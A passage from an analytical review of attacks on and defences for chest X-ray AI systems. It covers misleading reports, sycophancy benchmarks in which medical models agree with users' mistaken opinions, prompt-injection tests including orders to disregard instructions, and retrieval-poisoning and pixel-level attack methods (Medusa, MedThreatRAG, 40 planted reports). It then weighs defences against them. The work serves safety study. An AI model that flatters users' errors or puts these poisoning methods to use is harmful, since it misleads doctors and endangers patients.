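A simpler mistake is to attach another patient's report. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, using 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, half of them normal and half with one of five conditions. They asked eight models whether each X-ray was abnormal. They replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

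| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Correct image, opposite text | 18% | 17% | 26% |
| Opposite image, original text | 82% | 82% | 74% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the original diagnosis, which now matches only the text. GPT-5's 82% therefore means that it almost always followed the text, whichever X-ray it received. The accuracies also imply that the opposite text overturned at least 78% of the answers GPT-5 had got right. The paper gives this rate as 62%, but its own formula cannot produce that figure from these accuracies. It may be roughly the share of all 1,000 cases in which the text overturned a correct answer.

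The text that Restrepo and colleagues call "clinical history" came from radiology reports, which describe findings. Labelling software extracted the correct answers from the same reports, which gave the text a large advantage over the image. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. Two of the open models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, scored 50% from the image alone, no better than chance, so the text was almost the only useful information they had. The experiment shows convincingly that these models do not detect when a report contradicts the X-ray, but it is weaker evidence of how an ordinary history of symptoms and past illnesses would affect their answers.

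The team also added up to five invented reports, mostly on other parts of the body, such as the brain or a knee. These reports gave normal findings if the X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal findings if it was normal. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, but MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. The strongest models are evidently misled much less by a report about a knee than by a false report about the chest.

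### When the doctor's own question misleads

Misleading text can also come from the person using the assistant. A model that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion is called *sycophantic*. *EchoBench* (2025) found that most medical VLMs did this more than 95% of the time and were only moderately accurate. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models on radiology and pathology questions and also found that the medical models tended to be less accurate and more sycophantic than the others. GPT-4o was among the least sycophantic, but it missed 89% of cancers in the injection test, so a model that resists a user's opinion can still be misled by text in an image.

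*VSF-Med* covers a wider range of manipulated prompts, all about frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Its text attacks include orders to disregard earlier instructions, misleading assumptions and demands for certainty. In one example, the right lung had collapsed. A model first answered that the lung had worsened, but it answered that the lung had improved after the researchers added wording that favoured a less alarming reading. A doctor who believed this might delay urgent treatment.

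The overall scores are hard to interpret because they can't be converted into a share of wrong diagnoses. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, rated the answers from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability. On average, attacks raised the rating for prompt injection by 0.74 standard deviations and the rating for false medical content by 0.31. Llama 3.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o, with average increases of 0.75 and 0.32.

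The ratings may not be reliable either. *VSF-Med* reports a correlation between the two judges above 0.82 for every kind of vulnerability in one passage, and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another. It also reports an average gap of 3.06 to 6.32 points between their ratings, although ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 cannot differ by more than 4. The largest effect, 0.90 standard deviations, was for how long an attack's influence persists, which is also what the judges agreed on least. The paper is useful as a catalogue of ways to mislead a chest X-ray assistant, but its ranking of models deserves little weight.

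### Why text can outweigh the image

One explanation is that a model can often answer chest X-ray questions well without using the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this by keeping each question the same and changing the image. The June version of the paper covered nine systems and reported that a model with no access to images came within 5.7 accuracy points of the best vision-language model. In the revised version, which covers eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, the gap is 13.5 points. The text-only model scored 55.3% and the best vision-language model, Gemma 4, scored 68.8%.

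The text-only model received only the question, so even the lower score needs explaining. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, and the text-only model usually answered "yes", scoring 91.8%, higher than Gemma 4. On the questions that required the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and Gemma 4 was 10.4 points ahead on the questions both answered. A benchmark's mix of questions can therefore make a model appear to read X-rays when it has only learned which answer is more common.

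The researchers also replaced each X-ray with one from a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A model that relied on the image should have changed nearly all its correct answers. Three of the five VLMs changed only 48% to 54% of theirs. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as when it had the opposite one.

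If a model gets only a weak signal from the X-ray, even a modest clue in the text can change its answer, and a sentence that names a diagnosis is a strong clue. This helps explain the results with misleading notes. Training may increase the model's reliance on text over the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes an experiment in which further training raised accuracy on medical image questions but weakened the model's use of the images.

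Just mentioning a scan can change a model's answer. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested 12 open models on patients whose brain MRI scans contained no reliable sign of the disorder in question. Mentioning brain imaging in the prompt still raised the F1 of smaller models by up to 0.58. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models diagnosed patients better, because when illness is common, a model can raise its F1 by calling more patients ill.

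Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* reports that how much a model relies on text versus images changes with the complexity of the task. A model that resists false text in a yes-or-no test may therefore still follow it when drafting a report.

### When is it right to trust the history?

Radiologists are supposed to use the patient's history, so two different answers to the same image can both be sound. Suppose a faint patch on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, the patch raises the probability to 31%. If the patient also has a fever and a cough, and 40% of such patients have pneumonia, the same patch raises it to 73%.

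Some of the changed answers in the MC-CXR test may be of this kind. Its 12 options include "lung opacity", "consolidation" and "pneumonia", which can describe the same shadow. A radiologist who learned that the patient had a fever might reasonably prefer "pneumonia". The benchmark would count this as an error if the confirmed finding was consolidation. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and judged the false finding clearly plausible in 31 and the confirmed finding clearly valid in 43.

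Following a report that contradicts the image can be reasonable. In Restrepo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the X-ray. If the two kinds of error were independent, the text would be right in about 71% of disagreements in an ordinary set of cases. A model that always followed the text would do well in those cases, but it would fail if someone attached the wrong patient's report. The experiment used wrong text every time, which is a fair test of safety but does not show how often following the text would cause harm in practice.

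Relying on the accompanying text is a failure when the X-ray can settle the claim. A history of smoking changes what a small shadow probably means, but it cannot show whether the shadow is there. A preliminary note that reports a pneumothorax is only another reader's opinion of the same image. An assistant that repeats it adds no information and could do harm, because a doctor might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. It is safer for the assistant to report what the X-ray shows and point out the conflict with the note.

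False or missing histories can also mislead radiologists, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but their benchmark does not include radiologists reading the same false notes. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using 300 cases from several kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays. Some of its questions contain a false premise, such as asking about an abnormality that is not there, and the correct response is to reject that premise. A radiologist who had not helped write the questions failed to reject it 5.8% of the time. The radiologist scored 83.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy, safe refusal and use of the image, while the best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 69.2.

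## What happens when an assistant consults tampered records?

In the tests of misleading notes and swapped reports, researchers attached the false text to the X-ray themselves. An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up text on its own, usually the reports of other patients with similar X-rays. An attacker can mislead the assistant by changing the X-ray so that the assistant finds the wrong reports, or by planting false reports in the collection it searches.

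### How retrieval works

A typical system handles a new chest X-ray in four steps:

1. An image encoder converts the X-ray into a list of numbers, its *embedding*.
2. The system compares this embedding with the stored embeddings of earlier images or reports. The usual score is cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
3. It selects the highest-scoring entries, often three to five.
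4. It adds their reports to the prompt, and the VLM writes its answer from the prompt and the X-ray.

*Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind. The prototype finds similar MIMIC-CXR cases, drafts a report's summary from them and must cite the cases it used.

*Medusa* reports that, in tests without an attack, retrieval raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on pneumonia from 72.1% to between 78.4% and 85.4%, depending on the encoder used to search the archive.

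Suppose a healthy patient's X-ray arrives, the archive holds three reports, and the assistant reads the best two.

| Stored report | Score for the original X-ray | Score for the altered X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The lungs are clear." | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| B: "No acute disease." | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| C: "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe." | 0.92 | 0.95 |

For the original X-ray, the model reads reports A and B, both normal. After the attack, it reads C and then A, so the first report it reads now describes another patient's pneumonia. The attack changes no score by more than 0.03. An attacker who can write to the archive could leave the X-ray unchanged and add a fourth report that scores 0.96.

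Real scores can be this close together. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best match for each of 100 MIMIC-CXR examinations scored between 0.860 and 0.979. Chest X-rays share the same anatomy, which affects the score more than a small patch of disease does.

### False findings without an attacker

Retrieval can introduce errors even when nobody has tampered with the records. Idoko and colleagues gave the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5 each X-ray with the three best-matching reports from an archive of 400 examinations. In 76% of cases, the model's report contained a finding that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's report. Chance overlap would account for 18%. For 24 of 28 X-rays without any labelled disease, retrieval returned at least one abnormal report.

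The model often copied whole phrases. In 95% of its reports, at least eight consecutive words came from a retrieved report and did not appear in the correct report. Some of the copied text described another patient's catheter or missing breast.

Even so, retrieval doubled the F1 for clinical findings, from 0.201 to 0.402, because the model missed so many findings without it. When the researchers deliberately supplied reports with conflicting findings, F1 fell to 0.043. The test used only 100 examinations from 27 patients, and LLaVA-1.5 is not a radiology model.

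### Medusa: changing the X-ray to change the search

The attacker in *Medusa* can submit images to the system but can't see its internal workings or change its archive. The attack therefore uses four substitute models that match images with text. It chooses pixel changes that move the X-ray's embedding towards false reports and away from the true one, by minimising

−log(*F* / (*F* + *T*)).

Here *T* is e^(*s*/0.07), where *s* is the similarity to the true report, and *F* is the sum of the same expression over the false reports. If A in the example is the true report and C is the only false one, the loss falls from 0.93 to 0.56. An extra term favours changes that affect all the substitutes similarly, because these are more likely to work on an unknown encoder.

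The experimenters built an archive of 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones, and a similar archive for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). They attacked 100 MIMIC-CXR images that the system had classified as normal, so the success rate before the attack was zero. The system retrieved five reports per image. The table shows how often LLaVA-Med then reported pneumonia. For the older attacks, it gives the result of the more successful of two general methods, ENS and SVRE.

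| Largest pixel change | Attack | PMC-CLIP encoder | MONET encoder | BiomedCLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | Medusa | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 2 grey levels | Best older attack | 96% | 4% | 31% |
| 8 grey levels | Medusa | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 8 grey levels | Best older attack | 96% | 2% | 31% |
| 32 grey levels | Medusa | 99% | 87% | 93% |
| 32 grey levels | Best older attack | 98% | 10% | 39% |

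The attack's success depended heavily on the encoder. At 2 grey levels, it nearly always worked against PMC-CLIP but rarely against MONET. The paper attributes this to a weakness in PMC-CLIP. Another possible cause is that PMC-CLIP's image encoder, according to the paper's list of models, has the same design as those of three of the four substitutes. Attacks on classifiers also transfer better between networks of the same design.

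The abstract gives an average success rate of over 90%, but the average across both diseases, both VLMs and all three encoders was about 85% at 32 grey levels and 70% at 8. Only pneumonia reports by LLaVA-Med averaged more than 90%, and only at 32 grey levels. A radiologist might well notice a change of that size, but the paper reports no test of this.

The comparison with older attacks also favours Medusa, because only a report of pneumonia counted as a success. The paper describes one of the older attacks, ENS, as only pushing the X-ray away from the correct report, not towards pneumonia.

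### MedThreatRAG: filling the archive with false entries

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assume an attacker who can add entries to the archive through its routine updates. Their method, MedThreatRAG, adds false text (for example, a report with a negation reversed), X-rays made by an image generator, or X-rays paired with reports that contradict them. They asked two VLMs questions about images from MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray, a public collection from Indiana with 3,955 reports. The table gives F1 scores.

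| Archive | LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retrieval) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Clean | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 35% false text | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 35% synthetic images | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 15% mixed attack | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 35% mixed attack | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

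Under the heaviest mixed attack, three of the four combinations did worse than with no retrieval. But if the percentages refer to the share of stored entries, which is unclear from the paper, the attacker would have had to corrupt more than a third of the archive, or nearly 1,400 reports in a collection the size of IU X-ray.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that contradictory pairs do the most damage. Their tables have no separate row for these pairs, only one for the "mixed" attack, which may also include the other two kinds. The text also gives LLaVA-Med's lowest F1 as 47.08%, but in the table that figure is its precision and the F1 is 51.36%.

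The IU X-ray results for LLaVA-Med are hard to trust because recall is 1.2 times precision, to within rounding, in all eight conditions, including two not shown here. If every condition used the same test questions, the model gave the same number of positive answers each time, even though the attacks were supposed to change its answers.

### Forty plausible reports

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer false entries. They planted 40 image-report pairs, less than 1% of the archive, without knowing which X-rays doctors would later submit.

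The attack exploits the similarity of chest X-rays to one another. A program sorts a sample of images into 40 groups by their embeddings and finds the centre of each group. For each centre, it uses PGD, with a limit of 16 grey levels, to alter one image so that its embedding moves towards that centre, where it will be close to those of many future X-rays. On IU X-ray with the CLIP encoder, a planted pair was the best match for 32.6% of X-rays and among the top five for 75.9%. If planted pairs came up no more often than others, the top-five figure would be below 5%.

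GPT-5 rewrote the accompanying reports. The VLM might have ignored obvious errors, so the changes stay within the range of reasonable medical disagreement. For example, "unremarkable" might become "suspicious density", or viral pneumonia might become pulmonary oedema. When the researchers planted the altered images with their original, truthful reports, the VLMs' performance recovered, so the attack needed the false text to work.

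The paper's main table compares attacks on individual encoders with an average over clean ones, which makes the effect harder to see. Results for a third encoder, SigLIP, allow a direct comparison. The table below shows how many drafted MIMIC-CXR reports a panel of language models judged to agree with the radiologist's report on every medical fact. Each VLM read only the best match.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean archive | Poisoned archive | Cases where a planted pair was retrieved |
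|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.3% | 54.9% | 49.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 29.4% | 24.3% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-Med | 7.2% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 9.5% |

Every model still scored higher with the poisoned archive than with no archive, because most X-rays did not retrieve a planted pair. For all five models, the poisoned-archive score is almost exactly 78% of the clean score plus 22% of the score in the last column. This implies that about 22% of X-rays retrieved a planted pair, and that the researchers may have calculated the overall scores instead of measuring them in a full run. The harm was much greater for patients whose X-rays retrieved a planted pair. For these patients, GPT-5 was right about half as often as with a clean archive, and less often than with no archive.

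These figures are imprecise. Every clean-archive score is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests that the test used no more than 51 reports. With 51 reports, GPT-5's score of 54.9% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41% to 68%. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all tasks, including some with tissue slides.

Two doctoral students in medicine also tried to pick out the false reports from 200 texts. Their F1 was 0.09 when two texts were false and 0.49 when 20 were. F1 tends to be low when the target is rare, so the second figure is more informative. Radiologists might do better, since one published example contains the odd phrase "Mild bony abnormality observed". Nobody tested whether the altered images were noticeable.

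### What each attacker must be able to do

| | *Medusa* | Zuo and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | One patient's X-ray | Many archive entries | 40 archive entries |
| What the attacker needs to know | Which public models are likely to resemble the system's encoder | Little for simple false text; the system's gradients for optimised entries | A sample of similar images, and the encoder's output for altered ones |
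| Who is affected | That patient | Anyone whose X-ray brings up a false entry | Anyone whose X-ray brings up a false entry |
| Control over the error | A chosen disease | Partial | Little control over which patient or error |

Changing one X-ray suits an attacker who wants a particular false diagnosis, such as a fraudulent claimant, but the attacker has to repeat the work for each image. A planted report can affect many patients and stays in the archive until someone removes it. However, the attacker needs write access to the archive, and how hard that is to get depends on the hospital's security.

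Both poisoning studies understate the access their attackers need. Zuo and colleagues say the attacker needs no access to the model's weights, but their formula for contradictory pairs uses gradients of the model's answer. Yang and colleagues describe a black-box version of their attack, which takes about three hours to prepare all 40 images. This version must still repeatedly measure how close each altered image is to its target, so the attacker needs the hospital's encoder or a way to query it. This would be easy if the hospital used a public encoder such as CLIP.

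An attacker might not need the exact encoder. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2026), a study of non-medical systems, reports that its planted entries worked across four encoders without further adjustment, and that targeted attacks succeeded up to 56% of the time. It is unknown whether this would hold for chest X-rays, which are harder to tell apart.

### Language models as judges

*Medusa* uses the language model DeepSeek to judge whether a report indicates disease. Three annotators with medical training checked 500 reports, and DeepSeek agreed with the majority of them on 96.6%. The published rates imply that DeepSeek wrongly found disease in 6 of 250 normal reports, or 2.4%. Such errors are too rare to explain Medusa's 63% success rate against MONET, but they could account for all of the older attacks' 2%.

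However, a report can mention pneumonia without being convincing. DeepSeek was instructed to answer "yes" if a report contained any definite sign of the disease. One published success describes pneumonia in both lungs, then clear lungs. Another rules out pleural effusion, then describes the effusions on both sides as smaller than before. A doctor who read either report carefully would probably distrust it, so the success rate overstates how often the attack would deceive anyone.

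Yang and colleagues gave their judges a harder task, checking every fact in a drafted report against the radiologist's report. The combined verdicts of o3, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 correlated at 0.85 with the ratings of two medically trained volunteers on 100 reports. Judges that are consistently too strict or too lenient could still produce a high correlation. That bias would partly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but not if the judges tended to miss the subtle changes in severity that the attack introduces.

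Doctors and language models can also rank systems differently. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* compared answers to 100 invented questions about the dyes that make some scans clearer. Three language models used as judges rated a small model with retrieval above GPT-4o mini, but a radiologist who didn't know which model had written each answer ranked GPT-4o mini higher. Zuo and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, but their results don't show how an attack would change a full report.

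### No test on a hospital's own system

None of the three attack studies used a hospital's retrieval system. *Medusa* built its archives from Wikipedia, the medical wiki MDWiki and MIMIC-CXR. Zuo and colleagues simulated the update process, and Yang and colleagues built theirs from the training portions of public datasets. A real archive would differ in size and in its mix of normal and abnormal reports, both of which affect what a search finds. It might also contain the patient's earlier reports, which could contradict a planted one.

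A system can perform much worse at a new hospital than on public data, even when no one attacks it. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a retrieval-based report generator on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 22 local examinations. Its F1 for clinical findings fell from 0.483 to 0.071. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few examinations, but physicians also found unsupported comparisons with earlier X-rays in 9 of the 22 reports.

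## Which defences help, and by how much?

The four main ways to protect a chest X-ray model are to train it on attacked images, clean each image before the model reads it, reject images that show signs of tampering, and build the model so that no change within a stated size limit can alter its answer. Each can make the model worse on ordinary X-rays, which are nearly all the X-rays a hospital takes. A defence study therefore needs two results, one for attacked images and one for untouched images with the defence switched on. Every image-cleaning study described below omits the second result.

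### Training on attacked images

In *adversarial training*, the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form:

min_θ E [ max_{‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*} *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner part looks for the change *δ*, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. In practice, the program attacks the network with PGD, updates the weights using the attacked images, and repeats both steps on the updated network. With seven PGD steps per update, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

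Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images because some useful clues are fragile. Suppose a faint texture helps a network recognise early pneumonia, but a change of one grey level can erase or imitate it. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the texture, which makes it harder to fool but stops it from using a real sign of disease.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to avoid this drawback in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 191,027 CheXpert X-rays with *ε* = 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels. Such networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their average and spread across the current group of images. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so Han and colleagues gave each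 kind its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights.

Han and colleagues found no significant loss of AUROC on CheXpert with this *dual batch normalisation*. That was a lenient test, because it used only 202 X-rays and counted a difference as significant only if *p* was below 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from the NIH dataset, the network did slightly worse than an ordinary one at detecting some conditions, including an enlarged heart and atelectasis. They credit the network's accuracy to one set of normalisation layers and its robustness to the other, so someone has to choose which set to use for each new X-ray. That is difficult in practice, because a hospital does not know which images an attacker has altered.

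Six radiologists also rated *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's loss, for 100 chest X-rays. On a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear match), the maps averaged 0.57 for ordinary training, 2.20 for adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. A score of 2 meant a doubtful match and 3 a definite but partial one, so even the best maps were of limited use. The radiologists did not use the maps to make diagnoses.

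In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) used 6,432 X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither, and trained five networks with each of seven methods. Every method that included attacked images preserved accuracy on clean X-rays. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean lung ultrasound images.

Their own method, RTDA, also penalises the network for giving different answers to the clean, attacked and contrast-altered versions of an image. It performed better than plain adversarial training when X-ray contrast changed, but was 3 to 5 points less accurate under the stronger attacks. They attacked each finished network directly with PGD, using 20 steps instead of the 7 used in training, which makes this fairly good evidence. But they tried only PGD, and their budget of 2 appears to limit the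 total size of the change, not the change in each pixel, so their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

Adversarial training helped much less against the image-generator attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, by Basudha Pal and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC under each attack. The undefended scores match EfficientNet's in the 15-disease task, where it scored 0.7989 on clean images.

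| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | JPEG compression | Training with 50% attacked samples | Training with 75% attacked samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion attack | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |

The best defence recovered about a quarter of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack. That figure overstates the benefit, because the attack had reduced AUROC to 0.4441, and a program that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Smoothing, JPEG compression and training with 50% attacked samples all scored below 0.5 against this attack.

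Pal and colleagues do not report how the retrained network performed on clean X-rays. They describe adding premade attacked images to the training set, which is a weaker defence than the min-max procedure, where new attacks are generated against the network as it learns. They also do not say whether they generated new attacks against the retrained network. If they reused the old attacked images, a real attacker could do more damage than the table shows.

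### Cleaning the image first

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If an attack brightens one pixel and darkens the next, averaging cancels much of the change, but it also blurs fine detail in the lungs. In Pal and colleagues' test, smoothing raised the AUROC under the diffusion attack by only 0.0137. In Gabriel and Yusuf's test, it lowered accuracy under attack from 61.3% to 34.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers.

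Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that smoothing destroyed the texture the network relied on without removing the attack. But they smoothed only the attacked X-rays. If they had also smoothed the 150 clean ones and accuracy had fallen from 89.3% to about 35%, the blur alone would explain the loss.

Such a collapse would be surprising, because the blur was mild, with a standard deviation of one pixel. A programming error is another possible explanation. By default, the SciPy function they used blurs along every dimension of the data, so applying it to a whole batch of X-rays at once would have blended different patients' images. The paper does not describe this step in enough detail to tell whether that happened.

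The two smoothing results are compatible. If blurring shifts every patient's score by a similar amount, accuracy can fall sharply while the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. The attacks, networks and tasks also differed, and Pal and colleagues do not report how strongly they blurred their images.

Gabriel and Yusuf had more success with voting. They classified five shifted or mirrored versions of each attacked X-ray and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy to 72.7%. They did not test this on clean X-rays either, where mirroring could cause errors by putting the heart on the wrong side. They also count a short round of adversarial training among the failed defences, but give no result for it.

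A *denoiser* is a network that learns to remove an attack's changes from an image. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, built one for X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither. They trained it to make the classifier's internal scores for the cleaned image match those for the original. For the classifier used in training, the denoiser raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 82%, and accuracy on clean images was 91%. Training the denoiser to match pixels instead made no difference, because the attack's pixel changes were so small.

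When Kansal and colleagues moved the denoiser to a second classifier, COVID-Net, it cut accuracy under a transferred attack from 64% to 33%. F1 was 0.50 for normal X-rays and 0 for both diseases, which is what a program would score by calling every X-ray normal if the three classes were equally common. A hospital that bought this denoiser as an add-on for another product could therefore miss every case of either disease. Kansal and colleagues call the result with the original classifier "white-box" and the COVID-Net result "black-box", but the terms refer to whether the denoiser had trained with the same classifier, not to what the attacker knew.

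*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) tests an *autoencoder*, a network that converts an image into an internal code and then rebuilds it. The X-rays were of children with bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or neither. The defence raised accuracy by at most 16 points, for example from 31% to 47% for a VGG19 network under PGD, still far below the network's 84% on clean images. In one test, it lowered accuracy by 4 points.

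This autoencoder seems unlikely to help much, because it learned only to copy clean X-rays, not to repair attacked ones. Its internal code also holds 100,352 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixels, so it does not have to discard the attack's pattern.

The test may have been faulty. Accuracy under attack was about the same at a budget of 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level) as at 0.4 (about 100 grey levels). Precision and recall for clean images are also only about 0.35 in one table, although accuracy is more than 80% in another. Mismatched images and labels could produce scores like these without any attack, so the 16-point gain deserves little weight.

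### Detecting an attack

A detector only has to stop a suspicious image, so that a radiologist reads it without the AI's answer.

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add random noise to each image and measure how far the network's score moves. Suppose an attack has lowered a pneumonia score from 0.95 to 0.40. Noise can disrupt the attack's carefully chosen pattern and bring the score back to, say, 0.88, whereas a clean image's score would hardly change. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the image if the shift is more than twice the typical shift for clean images.

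On children's chest X-rays, the detector caught an average of 99.1% of successful attacks on a ResNet, 96.3% on an Inception network and 92.2% on a vision transformer. False alarm rates averaged 2.5%, 3.7% and 4.0% respectively. When the test included attacks that had failed to change the ResNet's diagnosis, the detection rate fell to 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does a patient little harm. Keeping only X-rays whose original score was close to the correct diagnosis raised the rate to 98.0%. A hospital could not select X-rays this way, because it would have neither the original image nor the correct diagnosis.

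Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If an attacker altered 100 of 100,000 X-rays, the ResNet version would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 2,500 untouched X-rays, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real.

The experiment also made the attacks easier to detect by stopping each one as soon as the diagnosis changed. The resulting image lies just past the decision threshold, so a little noise can change the diagnosis back. An attack that ran for more steps would probably be harder to detect.

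Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for statistical traces of attacks. They combined a convolutional network with a random forest, in which 200 decision trees vote using features such as the skew of the brightness values and the amount of fine variation. On radiographs of many body parts, the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was 0.919 at an attack budget of about 1.5 grey levels. The convolutional network alone scored 0.901, so the random forest added little. They also compare the 0.919 with 0.700 for adversarial training, but adversarial training is meant to keep the diagnosis correct, not to detect attacks, so the comparison is a poor guide to which method protects patients better.

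In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) directly compared detection with adversarial training, though not on chest X-rays. In each test set, half the images were clean and half had changes of about one grey level.

| Accuracy | No defence | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
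| Mammography | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was best on every type of image, and combining them was best only on CT. The figures in the detection column are inflated because they exclude attacked images that the detector rejected. On CT and mammography, the detector caught nearly all attacked images, so the results are almost identical to the classifiers' accuracy on clean images (75.4% and 76.4%). An adversarially trained network had to classify every patient's image, while the detector could refer the hardest ones to a radiologist. The detectors missed smaller changes more often, but those changes also caused fewer classification errors.

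### Guarantees within a stated budget

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. For the linear classifier described earlier, the arithmetic already proves that no change smaller than about half a grey level per pixel can flip its answer.

Large networks need a different approach. In *randomised smoothing*, which is unrelated to blurring, a program adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to many copies of the image and takes the majority answer. If the leading answer wins with probability *p*, no change of total size less than

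*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can overturn it. "Total size" means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area below it. Because the program estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, it has to use a cautious value.

For images of this size, even a small guarantee requires heavy noise. Noise with *σ* = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, could easily hide a small nodule. With that noise and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of total size up to 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by one grey level has a total size of 0.88, which is already over that limit. Covering changes of 8 grey levels per pixel at the same *p* would take noise with a standard deviation three times the whole range from black to white. The guarantee is also only that the model's answer will not change, so the answer may still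 be wrong.

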